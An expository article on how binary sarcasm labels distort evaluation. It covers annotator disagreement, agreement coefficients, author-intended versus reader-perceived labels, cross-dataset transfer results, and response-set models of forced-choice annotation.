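# Binary labels for sarcasm and other subjective judgments: how forced choices distort evaluation, and how to design better tests

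## What a two-way label asserts about a remark

Sarcasm detection is a task in natural language processing in which a program decides whether a remark is sarcastic. Researchers usually test such programs on remarks that people have already labeled "sarcastic" or "not sarcastic", and they test detectors of irony, toxicity and hate speech in much the same way. This method assumes that each remark belongs in one class. It also relies on a wider assumption, that an expression has a single identifiable interpretation. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) call this wider assumption "just a convenient idealization" in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*.

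The assumption fails for one reply in an online debate about evolution. A user had written about the stages of evolutionary theory. Another answered that, on this view, creationists should define the vocabulary of evolutionary biologists, and asked, "Would it then be ok for atheists to define the vocabulary of Christianity?" Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017), in *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, report that three of six paid online raters called this reply sarcastic. Two members of the group had earlier used a rule that needed only two such votes, and under that rule the reply was "sarcastic". The group then collected 25 further ratings. The sarcastic share was 0.48, or 12 votes, so a majority rule would label the same reply "not sarcastic", though it would have been "sarcastic" if one more of the 25 votes had been for sarcasm.

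The raters were judging a kind of verbal irony, in which a speaker says one thing and means another. In *Automatic Sarcasm Detection*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and Carman (2016) adopt a dictionary definition of sarcasm as verbal irony with which the speaker intends contempt or ridicule. Their example is a teacher who says "That's how assignments should be done!" to a student who has barely finished one. The literal meaning is that the student did well, the intended meaning is that the student did badly, and the student needs the context to infer the second from the first. The same words would be praise if the assignment were perfect. Gao, Nayak and Coler (2025) point out in *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest* that the intended meaning need not be the exact opposite of the literal one. Computational papers often use "irony" and "sarcasm" interchangeably, and Swanson and colleagues gave their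 raters no definition, partly because non-specialists tend to call all verbal irony sarcastic.

An annotator who marks a remark "sarcastic" therefore commits to several things at once. The writer meant something other than the literal proposition. The scorn in it is strong enough to count. And, once the label goes into a shared dataset as the correct answer, other competent readers ought to agree. "Not sarcastic" carries the same commitments in the other direction. (Whether the writer or the readers should settle the matter is a further question, since intention and perception can come apart.)

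### From labels to a score

A sarcasm test starts from a set of remarks. Annotators label each remark, and the designers of the dataset combine those labels into one gold label, which they treat as correct. The classifier then predicts a label for each remark, and a score summarises how often the predictions match the gold labels. Joshi and colleagues call this the most common way to set up sarcasm detection. Of the nine speech datasets that Gao and colleagues tabulate, eight use the labels "sarcasm" and "non-sarcasm", some with further labels for emotion or type of sarcasm.

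Suppose a model has labelled 100 remarks, 30 of which have the gold label "sarcastic". A confusion matrix counts each combination of prediction and gold label:

| | Gold: sarcastic | Gold: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Model: sarcastic | 18 | 9 |
| Model: not sarcastic | 12 | 61 |

Accuracy is the share of all items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, (18 + 61) / 100 = 0.79. A useless model can still have high accuracy, since always answering "not sarcastic" would give 0.70 here. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of the model's "sarcastic" answers that are correct (18 / 27 = 0.67), and recall, the share of gold "sarcastic" items that the model labels "sarcastic" (18 / 30 = 0.60). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.63. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

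These numbers depend on the gold labels. If the creationist reply were among the 18 matches and a different voting rule changed its label to "not sarcastic", F1 would fall from 0.63 to 0.61. Relabeling five such remarks would lower F1 to 0.50 and accuracy to 0.74, with no change in the model's answers.

A dataset's designers also need to measure how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, by Artstein and Poesio, surveys the coefficients that correct for this. In a separate work, Artstein gives an example of the problem in which two annotators look for gene-renaming passages in a text of about 19,000 tokens. If each marks 200 tokens and the two sets do not overlap, the annotators still agree on 98% of the text.

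Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if the annotators each kept their own overall rate of "sarcastic" labels but assigned them at random. If the labels in the table above came from two annotators instead of a model and a gold label, the annotators would agree on 79% of the items. One would say "sarcastic" 27% of the time and the other 30%, so chance agreement would be 0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.70 = 0.59, and kappa would be 0.49. For the gene-renaming annotators, kappa is just below zero. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be computed when some ratings are missing, and it can count a near miss as less serious than a complete one.

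Agreement on sarcasm varies widely. Swanson and colleagues report an alpha of 0.23 for their original ratings and 0.39 for the later ones. Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2026) report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 among three native speakers for *Yor-Sarc*, a dataset of 436 short Yorùbá texts. These coefficients measure how much raters disagree but not why, and what a test designer should do depends on the reason.

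### Why raters split

Some remarks have two readings, and the text alone does not show which one the writer meant. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Wow, they are such a great community", which could be praise or scorn without the surrounding conversation. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) uses "William is such a Cheesehead!", which raters must judge as derogatory or not. An American may take it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may recognise a slur from the Second World War. More context would often, but not always, resolve such cases. Swanson and colleagues suspect that some writers make a remark ambiguous on purpose.

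A reader can also be sure of what the writer meant and still hesitate over the label. The creationist reply plainly rejects the other user's position, but it is harder to say whether its closing question is mockery or just an argument by analogy. That doubt is about where sarcasm begins. Guerdan and colleagues call this vagueness, as distinct from ambiguity of meaning. It is clearest when raters score on a scale. In one item from the data of Leonardelli and colleagues, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four raters scored the response for sarcasm from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. If a test designer counts scores of 2 and above as sarcastic, the vote is tied. Raising the cutoff to 3 leaves one sarcastic vote out of four, and raising it to 4 leaves none.

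The three Yorùbá annotators could only label a text as sarcastic or not, and their rates of marking texts as sarcastic were 46%, 41% and 31%. Jimoh and colleagues report that, in a debriefing, all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence before using the label. This is an after-the-fact account from three people, but it fits the steady gap between their rates.

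Readers may also disagree because they differ in background, values or experience of a community. Khurana and colleagues call input that divides readers this way polyphonic. Their example is "I hate boomers", whose meaning is clear, although people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. Each reader may be entirely confident, unlike someone hesitating over a borderline case, but the two kinds of disagreement overlap a little when readers have stable personal thresholds, as the Yorùbá annotators did. For irony, Casola and colleagues (2024), in *MultiPICo*, found that demographic groups can differ significantly in what they label ironic. However, Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review work in which demographic attributes did not consistently explain disagreement about sentiment or word similarity, and they warn against inferring one person's labels from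 a group.

Finally, people make mistakes, such as misreading the item, forgetting an instruction or clicking the wrong button. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found a practical way to identify these mistakes in natural language inference, where annotators decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who wrote them. A label counted as an error if its own annotator no longer accepted any explanation for it. For example, one passage gave the price of newspaper inserts as low as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator had decided that this contradicted the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5, but withdrew the label on review because the passage sets no upper limit.

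The annotators upheld 89% of their 1,933 explanations. Removing the rest raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, so errors caused some of the disagreement. But the items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average. They came from a collection chosen for its split votes, so a random sample would probably show less variation. In a similar exercise, *ToxiREX* (2026), toxicity annotators reviewed their own disagreements. They had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they considered equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid.

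In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls plausible differences in how people label an item "human label variation", preferring "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. In the broad sense that matters for testing, an item is ambiguous if competent readers can reasonably place it under either label, whether because it has two readings, because the category is vague or because readers differ. Usage varies, and so do the remedies. In *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), "ambiguity" means that the instructions leave the answer open, and the proposed remedy is to improve them. The remedy for error is to retrain or filter the annotators.

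A vote count cannot separate these causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models an observed label as the sum of the item's true label, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendency and momentary noise. It also gives a version in which the true label itself may differ between annotators. To distinguish a stable tendency from a momentary slip, the same person must label the same item again, and few datasets include such repeats. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time. Even the 12 to 13 split on the creationist reply does not quite rule out error. Most of the raters in that study got about two-thirds of the clear-cut items right. If 25 independent raters had that accuracy, a remark with one correct label would still get 12 or more wrong votes about 9%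 of the time.

### Ambiguity under both labels

A reader who is unsure whether a remark is sarcastic is also unsure whether it is sincere. Doubt therefore applies to both classes, even though sarcasm is the hidden meaning that a reader has to detect. The voting rule determines which label the remark gets, but the remark is equally ambiguous under either one.

Swanson and colleagues report a case that mirrors the creationist reply. One user complained that activists were trying to normalise homosexuality, and another answered, "And this is a bad thing?" None of the six original raters called the answer sarcastic, but 52% of the 25 later raters did. A test designer with only the first six votes would have treated it as a safe example of "not sarcastic".

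Larger datasets show the same pattern. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, describe EPIC, a set of social media posts that annotators labelled for irony. The majority label is "not ironic" for 2,228 posts and "ironic" for 761, with a disagreement rate of 66%. The paper describes this rate as a share of annotations, but it must be a share of posts, because with two labels no more than half the votes on a post can go against the majority. Even if annotators disagreed on every "ironic" post, they must also have disagreed on at least 54% of the "not ironic" posts.

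The two classes need not contain equal proportions of disputed texts. In the Yorùbá data, annotators split two to one on 73 texts, and the published totals for each annotator and each pair imply that 45 to 51 of these were labeled "sarcastic" and 22 to 28 "non-sarcastic". Since the "sarcastic" class is also smaller, a larger share of its texts were disputed. Jimoh and colleagues report slightly more unanimity for sarcastic texts, but this does not fit their totals. Either way, a designer who reviewed only the "sarcastic" items would leave many ambiguous ones in the test.

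### Four points at which someone must choose

Between a reader's impression and a model's score, a binary test imposes a choice between two options four times.

A two-way label records an annotator's answer to a yes-or-no question. Swanson and colleagues asked whether any part of the response was sarcastic. They left out an "ambiguous" option so that annotators would try their best on every post, and told anyone who was unsure to use their best judgement. An annotator who found the creationist reply perfectly balanced still had to answer yes or no.

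The designers must next choose how to combine the answers. A remark with three "sarcastic" votes out of six became "sarcastic" under the two-vote rule, while one with twelve out of 25 would become "not sarcastic" under a majority rule. Neither gold label shows that the vote was even or nearly even.

The model must then also make a forced choice if the prompt or the program accepts only two outputs. It cannot answer "either," even if that is the best description of the reply.

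The last step is to score the model. Guerdan and colleagues define the standard measure as the probability that the model's response equals the combined human rating. Under this measure, one of the two defensible labels for the creationist reply earns full credit and the other earns none.

A designer can relax any one of these choices and keep the rest. Jimoh and colleagues keep the share of annotators who chose "sarcastic" for each text, so combining the votes doesn't hide the split. But their annotators still had only two answers, so a share of two-thirds could come from three confident readers, one of whom disagreed, or from three who were all close to guessing. If a designer instead lets the model reply "neutral" but keeps gold labels with two values, plain matching marks that reply wrong on every item, including those where the human vote was 12 to 13.

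## Deciding whose reading counts as correct

A gold label for sarcasm can record what the writer meant (intended sarcasm) or how readers understood the text (perceived sarcasm). This choice comes before any question about votes, because more readers' votes make a label a more reliable record of perception but don't show what the writer meant. Dataset builders mainly get labels from the author's own report, a hashtag the author attached, or the judgement of outside readers.

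### What each source of labels measures

The direct way to learn an author's intention is to ask. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2020) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to make the same point plainly. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old, so that nobody could write one for the survey. A linguist then read each sarcastic tweet with its explanation and discarded the tweets whose explanations were unclear or unjustified.

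The survey collected 1,236 sarcastic and 3,708 non-sarcastic tweets. After all the checks, 777 and 3,707 remained, so almost all the tweets removed had been labelled sarcastic. A tweet counts as sarcastic in this dataset if its author said it was and an outsider found the explanation convincing. The non-sarcastic label rests on little more than the author's word, which may be wrong. In iSarcasmEval, a later dataset built the same way, one user complained of losing a follower after admitting to being unwell, added "Dontcha love Twitter", and labelled the tweet non-sarcastic. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* that this label was a mistake. Each tweet has only one author, so there is no second opinion to check the label against.

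Hashtags also come from authors and take almost no effort to collect. A program gathers tweets that contain #sarcasm, #sarcastic or #not, or Reddit comments marked "/s", and labels them all sarcastic. Posts without a tag are usually labeled not sarcastic. One such Reddit collection has a million comments, according to *CEI* (2026), a benchmark for pragmatic reasoning. In their survey of the field, Joshi and colleagues attribute the method's popularity to this scale and to the view that only the author can say whether a tweet was sarcastic.

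But a tag can be the topic of a post, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and a post without a tag can still be sarcastic. None of the tweets in iSarcasm carried one of the usual tags. People may add a tag mainly when readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm. Most researchers also delete the tags before training a model, which can remove the sarcasm. The survey's example is "I totally love bland food. #not", which is an ordinary statement of taste without its tag.

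Oprea and Magdy compared sarcasm tags with annotators' labels on 1,832 tweets from an older dataset. The annotators had read the tweets with the tags removed, and they labelled 486 of the 831 tagged tweets (58%) non-sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy treat this as a reason to doubt the annotators, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the tags, or the practice of deleting them, since the annotators did not see the tweets as posted.

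Outside readers can label any text, and a test designer can recruit as many as the budget allows and measure how much they agree. Their labels record how those particular readers understood the text, often without seeing the earlier conversation or knowing the author's opinions.

### One set of tweets, two answer keys

Oprea and Magdy also asked three outside readers to label part of iSarcasm and took the majority vote. They chose readers of the same gender and country, to limit differences in how people define sarcasm. Even so, Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of readers was only 0.36, 0.37 and 0.39. The published comparison with the authors' labels covers 459 tweets, about half the size of the test set that the paper describes:

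| | Readers' majority: sarcastic | Readers' majority: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 26 (30%) of the 87 tweets their authors meant as sarcastic. Of the 111 tweets the readers found sarcastic, 50 (45%) were sincere according to their authors.

Suppose a detector recovers every author's intention, and a test designer scores it against the readers' labels. It labels 87 tweets sarcastic, and the readers' labels agree on 61 of them, so its precision is 61 / 87 = 0.70. The readers labeled 111 tweets sarcastic, so its recall is 61 / 111 = 0.55, and its F1 is 0.62. A detector that always matched the readers' majority label would also have an F1 of 0.62 when scored against the authors' labels, because swapping the two sets of labels swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged.

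The answer key can also reverse the order of two imperfect detectors. Imagine a cautious one that answers "sarcastic" only for the 61 tweets on which authors and readers agree, and a liberal one that does so for all 137 tweets that either side calls sarcastic:

| Detector | F1 against authors | F1 against readers' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (61 "sarcastic" answers) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Liberal (137 "sarcastic" answers) | 0.78 | 0.90 |

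The cautious detector wins on intended sarcasm and the liberal one wins, by a wide margin, on perceived sarcasm.

### Whether outside labels deserve trust

Oprea and Magdy conclude from their table that "third-party annotation for sarcasm should not be trusted". The numbers support a strong warning against relying on third-party labels to learn what authors meant, but they don't show that the readers were careless or that their labels are useless. The kappa between the authors and the readers' majority works out to 0.51, higher than between any two readers. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so this comparison slightly favors the majority, but the readers clearly picked up a good part of what the authors intended.

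The conclusion also depends on what the test is for. Oprea and Magdy themselves say that opinion mining needs the author's intention, while hate-speech detection has to consider how different audiences may interpret a post. A company that counts complaints about its trains wants to know whether "great service again" was a complaint. A moderator may want to know how a post will affect the people who see it, which the author's label cannot show. For that purpose, the 50 tweets that readers wrongly took as sarcastic are correct data about how people reacted.

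Abu Farha and colleagues repeated the comparison on iSarcasmEval in 2022 and added the best systems of the time. Five native speakers labelled each of 1,400 English texts, 200 of which their writers had called sarcastic. Against the writers' labels, the readers' majority reached an F1 of 0.613 and individual readers 0.523. The winning entry in a public competition, an ensemble of three language models, reached 0.605, though results from 2022 systems are little guide to what a current model could do. The human results remain useful because they show that the readers' majority was hardly closer to the writers' labels than in the earlier study, even with five votes per text instead of three.

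The readers and the system also made different kinds of error. In the published counts, the readers' majority vote found 161 of the 200 sarcastic texts but raised 164 false alarms, while the system found 128 and raised 95. Abu Farha and colleagues write that people did better on both kinds of text, but by their own counts the system did better on the non-sarcastic ones. The system would also have scored higher on accuracy, with 88% to the readers' 86%.

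People did much better when they could compare two versions of a text. In a second task, each of 200 pairs contained a sarcastic text and the same author's plain rewrite of it. The majority of readers picked the sarcastic one in 97% of pairs, while the best system did so in 87%. Much of the readers' trouble with single texts therefore probably came from having to judge each one with nothing to compare it to.

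Abu Farha and colleagues recommend avoiding third-party labels, particularly when the author's intention matters. Their evidence supports this only when the author's intention matters, because they judged third-party labels by how much they differed from the author's own.

### How far context closes the gap

Readers in that study usually missed sarcasm because they lacked information. Abu Farha and colleagues attribute 36% of the misses to a lack of context about the author and 33% to a lack of world knowledge. One sarcastic text praised Biden as a president "like none other we have had", which nobody can reliably classify without knowing the author's politics. Readers with more context would presumably agree with authors.

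Oprea and Magdy (2020), in *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online*, tested this with 240 tweets, half from British women and half from American men, all aged 25 to 34. Groups of readers first labelled the tweets from the text alone. In a second round, readers from the same groups got only a link to each tweet, so they had to open Twitter, where they could see the surrounding tweets and the author's profile.

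Readers who matched the British women in age, gender and country scored an F1 of 0.640 in both rounds. With context, they found more of the intended sarcasm (recall rose from 0.633 to 0.722) but also saw more sarcasm where the authors had intended none (precision fell from 0.648 to 0.575). For readers who matched the American men, F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.498. Most of the other groups improved somewhat, but no group got above 0.65 for either set of authors. Even with the profile and the neighbouring tweets, readers evidently still misjudged much of what the authors intended.

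Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024), in *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, varied the amount of context in a more controlled way. They collected written replies to conversational prompts and had people and language models judge each reply with a long context, a short one or none. Context helped both, but a long context helped people no more than a short one. The models followed the same pattern on replies that people agreed about, but differed from one another on disputed replies. A designer who collects readers' labels should therefore include at least a brief context, but has little reason to expect more context to settle the disputed cases.

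### Which readers

Different readers produce different labels, so "the readers' label" is also shorthand. In the study of British and American tweets, Oprea and Magdy changed one trait of the readers at a time. For the British women's tweets, women over 45 from the same country scored 0.548, against a baseline of 0.640, and fluent but non-native speakers of English scored 0.549. In both groups, recall hardly changed but precision fell sharply, so these readers found about as much of the intended sarcasm but saw more that was not intended. Changing only the readers' country, from Britain to the United States, made no significant difference. For the American men's tweets, neither country nor age had a significant effect. The paper's abstract lists country among the influential variables, but its results don't support that. Each group of authors contributed only 30 sarcastic tweets, so the study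 could easily have missed smaller effects.

India and the United States differ more in culture. In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) had two Indian linguists label American tweets and forum posts that American annotators had already labelled. On the tweets, the Indian annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 with each other but 0.52 and 0.51 with the American labels. Some disagreements came from unfamiliar names, such as footballers or Terri Schiavo, a woman at the centre of an American legal dispute. Others came from different experience. The Americans labelled the tweet "Suns out and I'm working,#yay" sarcastic, but the Indian annotators, used to a hotter climate, were not sure that missing the sunshine was a bad thing.

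Only two people took part, both women over 50, so some of the apparent cultural difference may be due to age. They also agreed with the American labels to different degrees, with kappas of 0.57 and 0.29 on the forum posts. Joshi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the Indian labels and tested them on the American ones. On the tweets, the F-score was 65, compared with 70 for classifiers trained on American labels. Differences of this size were not statistically significant.

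Dialect matters too. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) compared 22 Arabic speakers' labels for 1,400 texts in several dialects with labels from the texts' own authors. The F1 for sarcasm was 0.58 for Levantine speakers, 0.53 for the single Gulf speaker, 0.50 for Egyptians and 0.48 for speakers of Maghrebi dialects. They recommend that annotators label texts in their own dialect, and people tended to do better when they identified the dialect correctly. But Egyptians came third even though 131 of the 200 sarcastic texts were in the Egyptian group of dialects. Knowing the dialect evidently helps less than knowing the author's intention would.

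### Speakers and observers on the same scale

In most of these comparisons, authors picked out examples of their own sarcasm, while readers judged whatever they were given. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus removes that difference. To build it, Jang and Frassinelli (2024, *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*) wrote 72 short situations involving Steve, the acquaintance from the "hi" exchange described earlier. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you own no plants. In the first round, 60 people each replied to 32 situations in their own words. In the second, 128 people replied to the other 40. Nobody mentioned sarcasm until a participant had finished all the replies. Each participant then rated their own replies from 1 ("not at all" sarcastic) to 6 ("completely").

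Another 872 people, who could see the situation, rated the replies on the same scale. Six people rated each writer's replies in the first round and four in the second. Their agreement was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.46 in the first round and 0.56 in the second (0 means no agreement on how to rank the items and 1 means perfect agreement). If ratings of "somewhat" or higher count as sarcastic, the writers labelled 2,210 of about 7,000 replies sarcastic (31%) and the observers labelled 2,398 (34%).

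Similar totals can hide disagreement about individual replies. In *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (2025), Jang and Frassinelli use the corpus to study sarcasm that fails to get across. In one exchange, Steve asks about plans for a date and the reply is "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The writer rated the reply 6 for sarcasm, but an observer rated it 1. In another, Steve explains yet again how people eat in Japan, and the reply is "That's cool to hear!" The writer meant it sincerely and rated it 1, but an observer rated it 6.

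The corpus also records how annoyed the writers said they were and how annoyed the observers thought they were. Jang and Frassinelli tested whether annoyance could explain the failures. They call a reply congruous if the writer's ratings for sarcasm and annoyance fall on the same side of the scale's midpoint, as when an annoyed person is sarcastic. Writers and observers agreed more closely about sarcasm in congruous replies. In those replies, observers who judged the writer's annoyance more accurately also came closer to the writer's sarcasm rating. In the other replies, judging annoyance accurately did not help.

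The person planning the Malaysian dinner reported an annoyance of only 2, so this reply fits the pattern of sarcasm without the usual emotional motive. The analysis is correlational and covers a single emotion, and people can be sarcastic out of affection or for fun. But replies like this cause trouble in a test. Nothing in the words suggests anything but a literal reading, yet a model that reads the dinner plan literally is marked wrong if the gold label comes from the writer and right if it comes from observers. Before using writers' labels, it would help to check whether any informed reader can recover the intention from what the model will see.

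### Which labels do models fit?

The corpus also lets researchers test models on the same replies with two sets of labels. Jang and Frassinelli first did this in 2024, further training the language models BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labelled examples. All three matched the observers' labels better than the writers'. When the models were given the situation as well as the reply, F-scores were 0.72 to 0.73 with observers' labels and 0.67 to 0.68 with writers' labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that the models resemble passive observers, who have no access to a speaker's motives. Averaging offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, because each observer label combines four to six ratings, while each writer label is one person's rating of their own words.

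The 2025 study found the opposite pattern in generative models that were prompted without further training. On congruous replies, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, scored 0.64 against writers' labels and 0.59 against observers' labels, while BERT scored 0.72 and 0.77. Asking two of the generative models to judge as an outside observer did not improve their scores. Jang and Frassinelli conclude that generative models tend to adopt the speaker's perspective by default.

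The generative models may have matched writers' labels better because some of the observers' labels were unreliable. The study reports one generative model's scores separately for replies where observers largely agreed and replies where they were divided. Where observers agreed, the model scored 0.71 against their labels and 0.70 against the writers' labels. Where they were divided, it scored 0.53 and 0.58. Most of the advantage for writers' labels therefore appeared where averaging the observers' ratings and cutting the result at 3.5 had produced a shaky label. The comparison between the two families is also uneven, because BERT was trained on labelled replies from the corpus and the generative models were not. The study tested only four generative models, of about 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it gives no firm basis for predicting whether a much larger current model would match writers'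 or observers' labels better.

### What carries over from one dataset to another

If authors' and readers' labels describe different things, a detector trained on one kind should lose accuracy on the other. Oprea and Magdy may have found such a loss. The models they reproduced reached F-scores of up to 0.874 on older datasets but at most 0.364 on iSarcasm. *CEI* interprets this as evidence that models trained on Reddit's "/s" tags learn markers that differ from how people intend sarcasm. But Oprea and Magdy don't make clear whether they retrained the models on iSarcasm before testing them. If they did, the low scores show that iSarcasm is hard to learn from, not that detectors trained on one kind of label do worse on the other.

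Jang and Frassinelli ran a proper transfer test in 2024. They trained models on one dataset and applied them to others, including iSarcasmEval, with authors' labels, and Sarcasm Corpus V2, a set of debate posts with readers' labels. These are the F-scores for models trained on the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus with the replies alone:

| Model and source of training labels | Same corpus | iSarcasmEval (authors' labels) | Sarcasm Corpus V2 (readers' labels) |
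|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, writers | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| BERT, observers | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, writers | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, observers | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa, writers | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| DeBERTa, observers | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new datasets, mostly around 0.2. Although iSarcasmEval's gold labels come from writers, all three models did better on it after training on observers' labels than after training on writers' labels. When the training data included the situations, two models again did better with observers' labels, and the third did equally well with either.

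Results from models trained on the debate posts support the same conclusion. Their F-scores were 0.77 to 0.80 on held-out posts and 0.45 to 0.54 on iSarcasmEval. On MUStARD, a set of television dialogues with readers' labels, they scored 0.46 to 0.49 from the target lines alone. Their scores therefore fell about as much on another dataset with readers' labels as on one with authors' labels. The debate posts are full of angry sarcasm about abortion and gun control, the tweets often mock their own authors, and the replies to Steve are mostly friendly teasing. These differences in style and setting probably explain more of the drop than the source of the labels does. To measure the gap between intention and perception, a designer needs both kinds of label on the same items, because a drop between two datasets can also reflect other differences between them.

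Few recent evaluations use sarcasm labels supplied by the people who wrote the texts. *SEVADE* (2025), a detector built from several cooperating language models, reports results on four datasets without such labels: two sets of debate posts, MUStARD, and a set of tweets that researchers collected by hashtag and then had annotators label. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) defines a text as sarcastic when its literal sentiment is the reverse of what social norms would lead people to expect in that situation. This definition includes neither the author's intention nor any particular reader. Language models have also begun to replace annotators. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o labelled dialogue from an extended version of MUStARD and reached a macro-F1 of 67.5% against the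 existing labels. That score measures how closely GPT-4o reproduces one set of outside readings of scripted television.

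## Choosing the answers that annotators may give

Once a test designer has chosen the readers, the annotation form limits what they can report. On a yes-or-no form like the one Swanson and colleagues used, a reader who is torn leaves the same record as one who has no doubt. Other formats keep some of that doubt or tell the reader what to do with it:

| Format | The annotator's task | What a torn reader can enter |
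|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick one of two labels | Either label |
| Forced choice plus "unsure" | Pick a label or decline to | "Unsure" |
| Graded scale | Rate the remark, for example from 1 to 6 | Probably a 3 or 4 |
| Response set | Mark every label that is reasonable | Both labels |
| Written rule | Apply instructions that cover borderline cases | The label that the rule prescribes |

The form affects more than the doubtful cases. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language, then trained a BERT model on the labels from each version. The share of posts marked as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the models' performance and predictions. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups of annotators are unlikely to explain these results.

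### How a forced choice can hide agreement

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact account of what a forced choice loses. The paper is about language models used as judges, which rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers check such a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, much as sarcasm researchers compare a detector's answers with gold labels, so the argument applies to both.

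The account splits a forced choice into two steps. A reader first decides which labels are reasonable. These labels form the response set, which can contain only "yes", only "no", or both. The reader then picks one label from that set. If it contains both, the reader has to choose between them, perhaps out of caution or habit.

Let θ be the list of shares of readers with each response set, and O the list of shares of forced answers. Then O = Fθ, where F is a selection matrix that gives the chance of picking each label from each response set:

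| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks "yes" | 1 | 0 | f |
| Picks "no" | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

The share of forced "yes" answers is therefore the share who accept only yes, plus f times the share who accept both.

Suppose that 30% of readers think a remark can only be sarcastic, 30% think it can only be sincere, and 40% find both labels reasonable. If readers in the last group answer "yes" (sarcastic) 20% of the time when they must choose one label, the total share of "yes" answers is 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 38%. Now suppose that a model, run many times on the same remark, accepts the same labels in the same proportions but answers "yes" 80% of the time when it accepts both. Its share of "yes" answers is 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 62%. The test marks the model wrong because its usual answer differs from the human majority's, even though "yes" is acceptable to 70%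 of readers and in 70% of the model's runs.

A second model can make the comparison worse. Call the first one model A, and let model B never accept both labels:

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Forced "yes" | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 30% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 70% |
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 62% | 70% |
| Model B | 38% | 62% | 0% | 38% | 38% |

If a moderator wants to find remarks that at least half of readers could reasonably call sarcastic, only model A makes the right decision here. But anyone comparing forced answers would choose model B, because it matches the human shares perfectly.

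### Why more votes don't help

Forced answers alone can't distinguish model A from a model that really does find more sarcasm than people do. A human "yes" share of 38% fits the response sets in the example. It also fits a population in which nobody accepts both labels and 38% accept "yes", or one in which everybody accepts both and 38% choose "yes" when forced to pick. The share who accept "yes" could be anything from 38% to 100%. Recruiting a thousand more readers would make the 38% estimate more precise but leave that range almost as wide. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, makes the general point that infinitely many sets of response-set shares are consistent with the same forced answers.

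Knowing f would not be enough either. With f = 0.2, a forced "yes" share of 38% is compatible with anything from 38% to 100% of readers accepting "yes". To calculate how many accept "yes", we need β, the probability that a reader who answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". The share who accept "yes" is the forced "yes" share plus β times the forced "no" share. In the example, 62 of every 100 human answers are "no", and 32 of those 62 come from people who accept both labels. β is therefore 0.32 / 0.62 = 0.52, and the share who accept "yes" is 0.38 + 0.52 × 0.62 = 0.70. For model A, β is 0.08 / 0.38 = 0.21, and the share is again 0.70.

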